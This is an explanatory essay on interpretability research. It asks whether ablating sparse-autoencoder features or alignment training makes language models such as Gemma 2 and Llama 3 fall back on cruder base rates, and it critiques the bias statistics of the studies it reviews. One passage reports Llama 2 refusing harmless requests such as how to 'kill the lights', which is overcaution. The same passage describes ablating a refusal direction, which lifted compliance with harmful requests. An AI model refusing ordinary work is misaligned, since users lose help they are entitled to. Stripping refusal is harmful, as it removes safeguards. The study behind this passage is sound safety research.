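# When removing a learned feature makes a model fall back on cruder base-rate priors

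## Features, ablation and base rates

Engineers can switch off parts of a trained language model to stop it from stereotyping people, recalling a fact or refusing a request. Sometimes the model then gives cruder answers. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) had Google's Gemma 2 model match jobs to levels of education, then removed the internal features that most affected its answers to reduce its bias. The model then answered "Bachelor" every time for teachers and developers and 86% of the time for counselors, and its answers overall fitted US labour statistics worse than before.

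Shan and Mueller use the term "prior collapse" for a model falling back on cruder base rates after a learned feature is removed. A prior, or base rate, is how likely each answer is before anyone looks at the details of the case. For example, a doctor who knows only that a patient has a cough in January will guess a cold. The broader term "fallback" covers any intervention after which a model relies less on the details and more on a base rate. Direct evidence for prior collapse is thin. The term comes from one study of one model family, and several other failures produce much the same behavior.

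### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called the model's activity, and passes it through many layers. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next word. A feature is a direction or unit in that activity that responds to or drives something identifiable. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in several languages. When they set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

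A feature can respond to a category without affecting the model's answer. Shan and Mueller therefore chose both attribution features, which have a large estimated effect on the answer, and correlation features, which are active when a given category is present.

Single units in a model tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features with a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It works rather like a cook who tastes a soup, writes down the few ingredients in it out of a pantry of thousands, and then tries to make the soup again from the list. In symbols, the SAE rebuilds the activity x as

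x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

where each d is a feature's direction, each f(x) is how active that feature is on this input, and b is a constant. Training penalises both a poor copy and a long list. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained had up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average piece of text. The copy explained at least 65% of the variance in the activity, which leaves room for a good deal that no listed feature captures. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most or intervene on it and watch the result, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) sets out.

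### Ways of taking something out

Ablation means removing a feature or component and observing what changes. The rest of the network still needs a value in its place, so the experimenter has to supply one. Zero ablation supplies zero, and mean ablation supplies the component's average over many inputs. Both remove information about the current input, but a value of zero can also be misleading. If a thermostat's sensor is stuck at zero degrees, the heating runs flat out, whereas if it is stuck at the yearly average, the heating runs as it would on an ordinary day.

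Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the missing information "deletion" and the false information "spoofing". They tested the small model GPT-2 on completing sentences with the right name, and searched for the replacement constant that did the least harm. For the median component, this constant did 11.1% of the harm that zero did and 33.0% of the harm that the mean did, so most of the damage from a typical zero ablation came from spoofing. These were large components, not SAE features. Shan and Mueller, who set SAE features to zero, argue that with a well-trained SAE this amounts to mean ablation of the underlying activity. Their argument is most convincing for a feature that is inactive on most inputs, because its average is close to zero.

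Steering adds or subtracts a direction while the model runs. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) writes it as h + αv, where h is the activity, v is the direction and α is its strength. Steering resembles setting a bathroom scale five kilos too low, which still gives a heavy person a higher reading than a light one, whereas ablation resembles a scale stuck on one number. A steered model may therefore keep more of its sensitivity to the input than an ablated one. Steering still has side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) charted 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering one behaviour commonly changed others.

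Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows particular knowledge or behaviour, as when someone asks a company to remove their home town from its chatbot. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term for cases where nobody could tell the changed model from one retrained without the data in question. Refusing to answer, making an answer less likely and overwriting it with another would then need different names. Under this definition, giving a common answer in place of the true one could count as success, because a model that had never seen the home town might still guess, and might well guess a big city. Removal is hard to prove in any case, because results depend on how testers try to recover the lost material, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*.

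Refusal removal targets a chat model's tendency to decline requests, which sometimes extends to harmless questions that sound alarming. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, describe a Llama 2 model that refused to explain how to "kill the lights" in a bedroom. They ablated a direction linked to such false refusals, but their first attempt also raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%. After they removed the part of the direction that overlapped with proper refusal, compliance with harmful requests was 3.1%, while compliance with a set of harmless but alarming-sounding requests still rose from 14.8% to 65.6%.

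### KL divergence

To measure how far a model's answers lie from some reference, many studies use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With P(c) as the share of the model's answers in category c, and R(c) as that category's share in the reference,

KL(P‖R) = Σ P(c) × ln[P(c) / R(c)]

where the sum runs over all the categories. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they part.

Suppose that 80% of the people in some job hold a bachelor's degree and 20% hold something else. If a model answers "Bachelor" half the time, its KL divergence from these reference rates is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223. If it always answers "Bachelor", the divergence is 1 × ln(1/0.8), which is also 0.223, because a category the model never chooses adds nothing. The divergence can therefore be the same whether the model gives the common answer too rarely or too often.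 A rise in KL divergence shows that answers have moved away from the reference but not in which direction, so anyone who claims a fallback has to show the answers too.

### Three meanings of "base rate"

For a language model, "base rate" can mean the frequency of an answer in the training text, the model's answer to a prompt without content, or the frequency in the real world. These often differ.

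How often a word appears in training text affects how often a model chooses it. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 texts to sort into 14 equally common topics, and it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist". The model tended to choose a topic more often when its name was more common in Google's word counts (a correlation of 0.67). But the frequency of a description in text can be a poor guide to how common it is in the world. People seldom write that a banana is yellow, and *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that texts mention colour less often for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several. Models don't simply copy these frequencies, either. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that larger models came closer than smaller ones to human judgments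 of typical colour.

A prompt without content can be used to measure a model's default answer. Zhao and colleagues showed GPT-3 one negative and one positive film review, then put "N/A" where the next review should be. An unbiased model would have split 50–50, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The method takes little compute and is still used; *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) applies it once for each order of the answer options. However, the result changes with the wording and examples in the prompt, and "N/A" is not always free of content. *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that when the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and "N/A" replaces both, the model leans towards yes because the two texts match. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's texts. *Unsupervised Calibration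 through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models* (2023) instead averages the model's answers over many real inputs. This average is probably the most useful measure for detecting a fallback, since it describes how the model answers the relevant questions before the feature is removed, although it changes if the mix of questions does.

Real-world frequencies come from sources such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) compares them with frequencies in the training data and the model's output for 15 jobs, using OLMo 3, a model whose training data is public. Most of the jobs appear mainly with men in the fine-tuning text. But when asked for stories about workers of unspecified gender, the model made the worker a woman more often than the labour statistics would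 suggest in all but the most male-dominated jobs. Whether a return to the base rate would mean more men or more women therefore depends on which measure is used.

A model's default answers can also be far more skewed than real-world base rates. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) collected over 1.5 million fictional workers in 41 jobs from four models, and found that the models mostly gave each job a single dominant gender. An altered model that repeatedly gives one answer may therefore have done so before it was altered.

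### A test for fallback

A change counts as a fallback if three things are true after the intervention:

1. The answers depend less on the input.
2. They move towards a base rate that someone has measured independently.
3. The behaviour that the intervention targeted gets worse.

Totals alone cannot show that a model's answers depend less on the input. If six jobs in ten call for a bachelor's degree, a model that matches every job correctly and a model that says "Bachelor" at random six times in ten produce the same totals. A single output can also mislead. Templeton and colleagues set a feature for coding errors to a large negative value and gave the model a short program with a misspelled variable. The model gave the output as 3, as if the variable were spelled correctly. This answer still depended on the input, because 3 was the sum of the two numbers in the program, though it may look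 like a return to the normal case, in which programs work.

"Independently" means from something other than the altered model's answers, since otherwise any answer it defaulted to could pass for its prior. Shan and Mueller suggest that "Bachelor" is the most frequent category in the training data, but they do not count how often it appears. The requirement that the targeted behaviour get worse excludes cases where a common answer is harmless or even intended, such as when a model guesses a big city after successful unlearning.

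Four other outcomes can look like a fallback. In one, the removed feature was an inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses another tendency. Removing it strengthens a stereotype, but the answers still follow the job title or the name as closely as before. Shan and Mueller suspect that the features they removed may have been suppressing stereotypes in a version of their task where the model wrote the label before the job.

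Removing a feature may instead make the model switch to another specific cue, which can also count as falling back on a base rate. For example, a model that stops using a person's CV and relies on their job title has switched cues, but it has also fallen back on the base rate for that job. A claim of fallback should therefore specify which group's base rate is meant.

General damage is harder to rule out. Li and Janson note that a replaced value can conflict with the information left in the network and produce activity unlike anything in training. The model's answers then depend less on the input, but they usually scatter across the options. But a damaged model can also give the same answer every time, and if that answer is effectively random among five options, it has a one-in-five chance of being the most common one.

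The last possibility is a change in how often the model abstains (declines to pick an answer). Much of the evidence on this comes from a single benchmark.

### The BBQ benchmark

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a hand-written set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. The choices for each question are two people and some form of "unknown". In one example, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. The right answer to this ambiguous version is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds that the boy found the class too easy while the girl was afraid of failing, so the right answer is the girl. Other items reverse the roles, so that the facts contradict the stereotype. In a sample of 300 questions, individual people answered correctly 95.7% of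 the time.

*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) observes that a model which always chose "unknown" would appear unbiased on the ambiguous questions alone. It would get the disambiguated questions wrong, because "unknown" is not the correct answer to them.

The bias score also depends on how often the model abstains. The score is 2s − 1, where s is the stereotyped share of the answers that pick a person. For ambiguous questions, Parrish and colleagues multiply this by the share of questions on which the model failed to say "unknown". If a model says "unknown" to 80 of 100 ambiguous questions and picks the stereotyped answer in 15 of the other 20, its score is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If, after some intervention, it says "unknown" to only 20 and picks the stereotyped answer in 60 of the other 80, its score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Measured bias has quadrupled, even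 though the model still follows the stereotype in three quarters of the answers that pick a person.

The benchmark pairs each question with its opposite, so it also includes the question of who is good at maths. A model that answers "the girl" to both fits the stereotype once and contradicts it once, so its bias score is zero. *BharatBBQ* (2025), an Indian version, classes this habit as a lexical bias, not a stereotype. But a model falling back on one group would give the same answers, and the bias score would miss it. Accuracy would reveal the fallback, because the model would get every ambiguous question wrong and about half of the disambiguated ones.

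## Removing education features from Gemma 2

The test in which Shan and Mueller found prior collapse has no "unknown" option, unlike BBQ. They gave Gemma 2 lists of eight jobs and told it to write a level of education after each one: high school, associate (a two-year college degree), bachelor, master or doctoral. They discarded any other reply. On average, about 96% of the labels were still valid after ablation, so the result probably isn't due to a change in how often the model abstained. Shan and Mueller presented the study at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.

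### The education task

The 41 jobs range from janitor and cashier to physician and CEO. Each one appears in eight lists with different neighbours, which makes 41 lists and 328 answers. The 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 always wrote its most probable next word (greedy decoding), so a given list always led to the same answers. The eight answers for "teacher" could differ only because the rest of the list differed. Shan and Mueller's figure of 75% Bachelor for teachers means that the model answered "Bachelor" in six of the eight lists. It doesn't measure how confident the model was in each answer.

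For each of 41 jobs, Shan and Mueller measured the KL divergence between the model's answers and the education of Americans in that job. They then averaged the results, counting a higher average as more bias. The scores appear to be in bits (base-2 logarithms), which makes them 1.44 times as large as they would be with natural logarithms. Shan and Mueller give the model's race score both as 0.910 and as 0.455 of the maximum, so the maximum must be 2, the number of bits needed to pick one of four options.

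The reference figures describe the education workers have, which may differ from the education their jobs require, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Measures of education and training*. The prompt mentions neither. The Bureau lists a bachelor's degree as the typical way to become a registered nurse, so answering "Bachelor" every time is reasonable for nurses. But only 42.5% of registered nurses had a bachelor's as their highest degree in 2009, according to *Educational attainment for workers 25 years and older by detailed occupation*, an older edition of the reference table. Measured against those figures, always answering "Bachelor" scores 1.2 bits of bias.

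### Attribution and correlation features

A feature's attribution score estimates its indirect effect, which is how much the feature raises the log-probability of the answer the model gives:

IE(f) = log p(y | f) − log p(y | f = 0)

Here y is the first piece of the answer, and f = 0 means the same run with the feature set to zero. If "Master" has a probability of 60% with the feature and 30% without it, the indirect effect is ln 2, or about 0.69. Each layer has at least 16,000 features, too many to test one at a time, so Shan and Mueller approximated the effects with integrated gradients. This method raises the features from zero to their actual values in small steps, measures how sensitive the answer is to each feature at each step, and multiplies the average sensitivity by the feature's activity.

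A simpler score is the correlation between a feature's activity and whether the model gives a particular answer, such as "Doctoral". But a feature can correlate with an answer without causing it, so removing the feature may not change the answer.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features in Gemma 2, which mainly respond to the text, from output features, which change what the model writes. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but turning it up did nothing useful, and at a high setting the model repeated "school". Turning up a feature for "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few features scored high on both counts. Keeping only the features with the strongest effect on output roughly doubled the number of words related to the intended concept in steered texts, while keeping random subsets of the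 same size brought no significant improvement. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that choosing the features with the highest correlation scores is not the best way to steer. An SAE may split one concept among several similar features, so removing those at the top of a list can leave near-copies in place.

Shan and Mueller ranked the features in each layer by both scores and took the top 100 from each ranking. They also tested the features on both lists and those only on the attribution list. They set each group to zero at the last token of each job's name, just before the model wrote the label. Across 42 layers, a full set could contain up to 4,200 features. In most layers the top 100 held 75–85% of all the attribution, so attribution ablation removed most of what was driving the answers.

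The features came from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind's release of SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2. Nearly all of these SAEs were trained on the base model, before Google trained it to follow instructions. Only layers 9, 20 and 31 of the instruction-following version have their own. Shan and Mueller tested the instruction-following version but list features from layers 29, 33, 37 and 39, so they evidently used base-model SAEs for at least some layers. Lieberum and colleagues found that base-model SAEs transfer well as measured by the increase in the model's prediction error, but less well as measured by how closely they reproduce its activity. They suggest that instruction training adds some new features for chat. A base-model SAE could miss those features, and they might matter in a task that consists of following instructions about a list.

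### How the answers changed

The education score was 1.692 before any ablation. The table gives the score after each ablation. For some of these, Shan and Mueller chose the features using a different task, in which the model assigned a race or a gender to each job.

| Task used to choose the features | Attribution | Correlation | Intersection | Attribution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of each job | 2.969 | 1.172 | 1.600 | 2.872 |
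| Race of each job | 2.018 | 1.565 | 1.614 | 2.927 |
| Gender of each job | 2.266 | 1.650 | 1.677 | 2.266 |

Removing the education attribution features raised the score by 75.5%, and removing the education correlation features lowered it by 30.7%.

Shan and Mueller report that attribution ablation shifted three of the jobs toward Bachelor. Teacher went from 75% Bachelor and 25% Master to 100% Bachelor. Counselor went from 75% Master and 25% Bachelor to 86% Bachelor and 14% High school. Developer, previously 12% Master, also went to 100% Bachelor. They infer that attribution features hold "statistical shortcuts" and that without them the model falls back on the most frequent category in its training data.

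Each job had only eight lists, so these percentages represent very few answers. At least nine of the 328 answers changed across these three jobs: two for teacher, one for developer and at least six for counselor, where one of the eight was apparently invalid (86% is six out of seven). Shan and Mueller call the shift to Bachelor systematic, but they don't report the distribution of answers for the other 38 jobs after this ablation.

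Correlation ablation lowered the average score, but the answers for some jobs became less accurate. Lawyers went from 100% Doctoral to 43% Doctoral, 29% Master and 29% Bachelor. (The main text describes lawyers as moving towards doctorates, but the percentages in the appendix show the reverse.) In the 2009 table, 96.5% of lawyers have a doctoral or professional degree, so measured against that table, the score for lawyers rose from about 0.05 to 2.0 bits. One list in eight now gave teachers a high school education. When answers spread out like this, they may also depend less on the job, even if the average score improves.

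### Whether "Bachelor" was a base rate

The available frequencies don't support the claim that Bachelor was a base rate, though they don't include how often each degree appears in the training data. Before the ablation, the model's most common answer across all jobs was Associate, at 40.5%, followed by Bachelor at 31.1%. Among US workers in the 2009 table, the most common level was a high school diploma, at 26.8%, compared with 20.8% for a bachelor's degree. In 2024, 35.7% of jobs usually required a high school diploma and 25.0% a bachelor's degree, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Typical Entry-Level Education*.

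Bachelor could still be the default for professional jobs, such as teacher, counselor and developer. The ablation may have removed the information that distinguishes these professions from each other but kept the information that they are professions. In that case, the answers for janitor and cashier should have stayed the same, whereas a single default for all jobs should have changed them to bachelor too. The published figures don't include the post-ablation answers for those two jobs, which would settle the question.

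The list format is another possible explanation. The model writes eight labels in a row, and each can depend on the earlier ones. If the ablation removed information about the current job, the model might have repeated the previous label, so a single "Bachelor" could have started a run of them. Asking about one job per prompt would test this.

### One job among 41

The average rose by 1.28 bits, or 75.5%, which suggests that the collapse was widespread. The three published examples rose by less than the average. On the 2009 figures, the switch to Bachelor added about 0.8 bits for teachers, 1.1 for counselors and 0.4 for developers, so some other jobs must have risen by more.

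A collapse across all 41 jobs might explain the increase, since answering "Bachelor" every time would give a KL divergence of 2.5 bits for farmers and 7.0 for lawyers. But a single absurd answer could also account for most of it. KL divergence is infinite when the model picks a category that is empty in the reference data. Programmers usually avoid this by replacing the zero with a tiny number, which makes the score very large instead. In an appendix on error measures, Shan and Mueller report that the score for the worst-affected job in an education test rose by as much as 39.9, without naming the job or the ablation. A rise of 39.9 bits needs a reference share of about one in a trillion, which is a typical substitute for zero. "Bachelor" is too common in the reference data to produce that rise, even for lawyers. Answering "Associate" every time would be enough for lawyers or physicians,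 because the 2009 table puts 0.0% of either group at that level.

If this 39.9-bit rise came from the attribution ablation of education features, that one job contributed 39.9/41 = 0.97 bits of the 1.28-bit average rise. The average rise for the other 40 jobs would then be only 0.31 bits, and the largest single effect would be a shift to an answer other than Bachelor.

There is some reason to think it does belong there. Summed over the 41 jobs, scores rose by 52 bits in that condition. Only two other ablations in the table raised the total by more than 39.9: removing the attribution-only features for education and removing those for race. In the remaining conditions, improvements in other jobs would have had to cancel part of the rise. These three conditions all scored between 2.87 and 2.97, and the next highest score is 2.266. The race result is especially odd because removing the attribution-only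 features did more harm than removing the full attribution set that contains them, which scored 2.018. The difference of 0.91 is close to what a single job would add by switching to a category with a share of zero.

This evidence is circumstantial, and the scores for each job could contradict it. Until someone publishes them, the 75.5% is a poor measure of how much the model defaulted to Bachelor.

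### Damage and the missing control

General damage to the model may explain part of the result. Attribution ablation raised the perplexity of the education lists, a measure of how poorly GPT-2 predicts them, by 31%. Correlation ablation raised perplexity by an average of 4% across all the tasks. Shan and Mueller use perplexity to detect messy formatting, such as stray dashes and full stops. A list with "Bachelor" on every line should if anything be easier to predict, so the 31% rise suggests that something else went wrong too. But perplexity and bias don't always rise together. In the task of assigning genders to jobs, attribution ablation raised perplexity by 70.5% but slightly reduced bias.

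Removing features chosen for one task also caused damage in another. When Shan and Mueller removed attribution features chosen for their effect on race or gender labels, the education score rose to 2.018 and 2.266. These features may therefore support steps that all three tasks share, such as identifying the job or keeping the list in order. The top attribution features from the tasks that matched names to a race or gender also suggest this, because they respond to dates, numbers, technical prose and computer code. Shan and Mueller take this as a sign that the model treats formal language as a proxy for competence, which it links to race and gender. A simpler reading is that features for structured text help the model fill in a structured list.

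Shan and Mueller did not check whether the answers still converge on Bachelor when the same number of features is removed at random. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a random control on another task with the same model. They told Gemma 2 to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, then removed features from one layer. Removing features that both carried information about truth and strongly affected the answer flipped 13–27% of the answers, while removing random sets of the same size flipped 1%. This makes it more likely that the education result depended on which features were removed. But Tiwari and colleagues removed at most 54 features in these tests, and removing thousands at random could do much more harm.

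The experiment by Tiwari and colleagues also shows that ablation can push answers in one direction without any base rate. After 16 features were removed, 86 of 800 answers changed from true to false and only 4 changed from false to true, and the model did not become more accurate. They explain that the features had supplied evidence for "true", so removing them favoured "false". Something similar may have happened with the counselors. If the removed features mainly supported "Master", the model would have switched to the runner-up, "Bachelor".

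### Race and gender

Attribution ablation worked much better against racial stereotypes than against gender stereotypes. When Shan and Mueller removed the attribution features that mattered for matching names to races, the race score for jobs fell from 0.910 to 0.599, while accuracy at matching the names fell only from 94.9% to 92.9%. The equivalent ablation for gender slightly lowered the score, from 0.686 to 0.644, and slightly raised accuracy, from 87.3% to 88.0%. Most individual jobs kept exactly the same gender score.

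However, the race and gender scores use an even split as the reference for every job, so a model can get a perfect score by ignoring the job and spreading its answers evenly. The education reference varies by job, so ignoring the job lowers the score. Losing information that distinguishes jobs could therefore have helped the model on race and hurt it on education. If so, the contrast between the two results is weaker evidence about how Gemma 2 represents race and education than it seems.

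Race ablations could also backfire. Removing the intersection features from the name task nearly doubled the race score, to 1.784, while accuracy on names stayed at 95.1%. The score reaches its maximum of 2 when each job gets a single race in all its lists, so 1.784 is close to total concentration. It doesn't show whether all the jobs got the same race, which would resemble a collapse, or different jobs got different races, which would be a stronger stereotype. Invalid answers may also have inflated the score. On average, only 73.6% of the race labels for jobs were valid after ablation, and a job with only one valid answer automatically scores 2.

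Correlation features, the better choice for education, were a poor choice here. Removing those from the task of assigning races to jobs cut accuracy on names to 81.1% and raised the race score to 1.011. (The main text calls this a minimal improvement in bias, but the table shows an increase.)

### Other tests and a smaller model

Shan and Mueller also tried the gender ablations on WinoGender, 720 sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun goes against the stereotype for the job. Attribution ablation raised accuracy on those 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%, which is good evidence that the benefit extends beyond lists of jobs. But ablating the other three sets of features raised it to between 78.3% and 78.9%, so the best and worst sets differ by only about three sentences. Since all four sets helped almost equally, ablating randomly chosen features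 might have helped too.

In the smaller 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, attribution ablation again made the model overuse "Bachelor". This fits a fallback to base rates better than the main result does, because "Bachelor" was already the smaller model's most common answer, at 41.3%. But its education score rose by less than 3%, and did so whichever features Shan and Mueller removed. The model was also poor at the task before ablation, scoring 0.443 of the maximum possible bias, compared with 0.176 for the larger model. They could not repeat the ablations on Meta's Llama 3 models because the existing SAEs gave attribution scores that were zero or too low to use.

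## Alignment training that made Llama 3 overlook race

Training can weaken a concept inside a model without anyone ablating it. Once a model has learned to predict text, companies usually give it alignment training, which rewards helpful and harmless answers. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's Llama 3 models before and after this step. The aligned model mostly rejected racial stereotypes stated outright in a prompt. But when asked to pair words, it matched "black" with weapons, guilt and unpleasantness more often than the unaligned base model did. Sun and colleagues argue that alignment had made the model treat "black" and "white" as colours where they could also mean race.

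### Explicit and implicit bias

Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people state when asked their opinion, from implicit bias, which shows in quick associations. Sun and colleagues adapted both ideas in 9,232 prompts, matching the explicit and implicit prompts in length, wording and content. An implicit prompt gives the model two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and tells it to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. An explicit prompt states a pairing and asks whether the model agrees with it.

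An unbiased model should agree with almost none of the stereotyped statements, and should pair "black" with the negative word half the time. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, alignment cut explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.13% but raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%. The aligned model's implicit bias was only 38.5% when it sorted names such as DeShawn and Jake instead. When the prompt told it to consider black and white purely as colours, implicit bias was 93.6%, almost the same as without the instruction.

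Word-pairing tests are indirect, but they don't necessarily capture automatic associations, as the word "implicit" implies. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) gave a similar test to 40 Dutch speakers, who matched street slang and standard Dutch words to names. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, every answer followed the stereotype, which suggests that people had spotted the categories and were deliberately applying a rule.

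The rise to 91.4% may also come partly from the base model's weakness at following instructions. A model that guessed would score about 50% on the implicit test. If the base model guessed on 66% of the prompts and otherwise answered as the aligned model did, it would score 0.34 × 91.4 + 0.66 × 50 = 64.1%, which was its actual score. In that case, alignment would have exposed an association that was already there. Hiring experiments give this idea some support. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) found in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* that candidates' qualifications had almost no effect on base models' choices, and that alignment increased the weight of every qualification by 235–352%.

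### Patching "black" and "white" into a question

To find out whether the models treated the two words as races or colours, Sun and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. They did this in the smaller 8-billion-parameter models:

1. They asked the model whether the word "something" refers to race or color, and recorded the probability of each answer.
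2. They ran a word-pairing prompt and saved the model's activity at "black" or "white" in one layer.
3. They asked the first question again, but replaced the activity at "something" with the saved activity, and recorded how the two probabilities changed.
4. They repeated this for every layer and averaged the changes.

The race-blind score is the average change in the probability of "color" minus the average change in the probability of "race". If patching raised "color" by 10 percentage points and lowered "race" by 9, the score would be 0.19. A positive score means the saved activity pushed the answer towards colour.

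| Words in the original prompt | Aligned, implicit | Aligned, explicit | Base, implicit | Base, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 0.188 | 0.005 | −0.022 | −0.051 |
| Racial names | −0.345 | −0.334 | −0.038 | −0.042 |
| "Black" and "white", purely as colours | 0.189 | 0.096 | −0.022 | −0.030 |

In the aligned model, the implicit prompts scored almost the same whether or not the words were described as colours. The two sets of results also had a correlation of 0.944 across layers. Names pushed the answer strongly towards race, so the model could still represent race when the words made it obvious.

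The base model's scores are harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues take a score near zero to mean that the model represents race and colour equally. But the base model scored near zero for everything, including names like DeShawn, which have nothing to do with colour. The simplest explanation is that the base model is bad at answering the question, whatever activity someone patches into it. If so, comparing 0.188 with −0.022 doesn't show that alignment weakened the concept of race.

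A second method gives better evidence of weakening. Sun and colleagues patched the activity into a prompt that told the model to describe it, then sorted the descriptions into race, colour and nonsense. The average number of descriptions about race fell from 96.44 in the base model to 24.75 in the aligned one on implicit prompts, and from 129.64 to 51.89 on explicit prompts. However, the models wrote these descriptions themselves, and alignment may have taught the model to write about race less often even when its activity still represents race. Alignment did not stop the model from writing about race altogether, since some of the aligned 70B model's descriptions were openly racist.

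### Restoring the concept of race

If overlooking race causes the implicit bias, making the model represent race should reduce that bias. Sun and colleagues saved the aligned 8B model's activity at "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white". They then replaced the original activity with the saved activity while the model did the word-pairing task, in up to ten consecutive layers at a time.

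Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, a little over half of the way to an even split. The link between "black" and weapons fell from 90% to 57.5%, the link with unpleasant words from 100% to 75%, and the link with guilt from 100% to 82.5%. Each of these figures comes from 40 prompts, so a fall from 100% to 75% means that ten answers changed. (The paper's introduction credits this method with a 54.9% reduction, but that figure belongs to the fine-tuning experiment.)

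Replacing activity in the early layers worked best, and after layer 18 it did little or nothing. Sun and colleagues conclude that awareness of race matters most at an early stage. But early replacements might have more effect whatever their content, because the model copies information from each word to the words after it as a prompt passes through the layers. By the later layers, the original "black" may already have influenced the answer. Sun and colleagues also report no control in which they inserted activity from an unrelated phrase, which would have helped to rule out general damage to the model. Such damage would push the answers towards 50%, which looks like less bias on this test.

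The fine-tuning experiment had a larger effect. Sun and colleagues trained the model on 431 pairs of texts using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The first text in each pair used "black" and "white" ambiguously, and the second treated them as races.

| Layers with added weights | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Biased answers on BBQ | No clear answer |
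|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
| 1–20 | 42.3% | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| 21–32 | 58.7% | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |

Adding weights to every layer reduced explicit bias to 0.5%, but 16.8% of responses then gave no clear answer, even when the prompt contained enough information to choose one. The early-layer model gave a clear answer over 96% of the time, so abstention can't account for most of its improvement.

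It is less certain that the improvement came from the concept of race. The training texts do more than label black and white as races. One describes how bias in society leads people to expect different things of Black and White leaders and to criticise them differently. Training on 431 texts of this kind also teaches the model about discrimination, and that alone might make it less likely to pair "black" with "guilty". Training on neutral sentences about race, such as census descriptions, would separate the two effects.

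### Colour connotations or an inhibitor without a trigger

Llama 3 fits the definition of a fallback less well than the Gemma 2 model that lost its education features. Training seems to have weakened a representation without any ablation, and restoring that representation helped. Llama 3 does meet one condition, since alignment is supposed to reduce bias and implicit bias got worse. But the aligned model did not simply return to its pretrained rate. It ended up at 91.4%, much further from an even split than the base model's 64.1%.

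The model may instead have fallen back on the good and bad connotations of colour words. Black moods and blackmail are bad, for example, and white lies are harmless. This would explain why telling the model to think only of colours made almost no difference. Some of the weapon pairings may simply be descriptive, since pistols are more likely to be black than gelato is. Sun and colleagues still count such pairings as biased because a reader could plausibly take them as racial. Showing that this was a fallback would require measuring the connotations independently, for example by giving the base model the same task with the instruction to think only of colours.

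Sun and colleagues prefer another explanation, in which alignment gives the model an inhibitor that suppresses racial stereotypes only when the model represents race. The score for names supports this, because it was 38.5%, whereas stereotypes in the training text should push it above 50%. However, the score counts every response without the stereotyped pairing as unbiased, so refusals could also have lowered it.

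The 8B model's explicit answers are a problem for the inhibitor account. On explicit prompts, its activity leaned no more towards colour than towards race (a score of 0.005), yet it agreed with 61.1% of the stereotypes. The larger model agreed with only 8.13%, so it may have an inhibitor that is weak or absent in the 8B model. But the patching and restoration experiments all used 8B models.

Under both explanations, restoring race should reduce the bias. If connotations are responsible, changing the meaning of "black" from a colour to a race removes them without any inhibitor. Sun and colleagues ran the injection only on the aligned model. Repeating it in the base model, which has had no alignment training, would help to tell the explanations apart. A similar fall in bias there would favour connotations, whereas a fall only in the aligned model would favour an inhibitor. For now, connotations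 explain the word-pairing results with fewer assumptions, but they don't explain why the names scored below 50%.

### Later evidence on alignment and implicit bias

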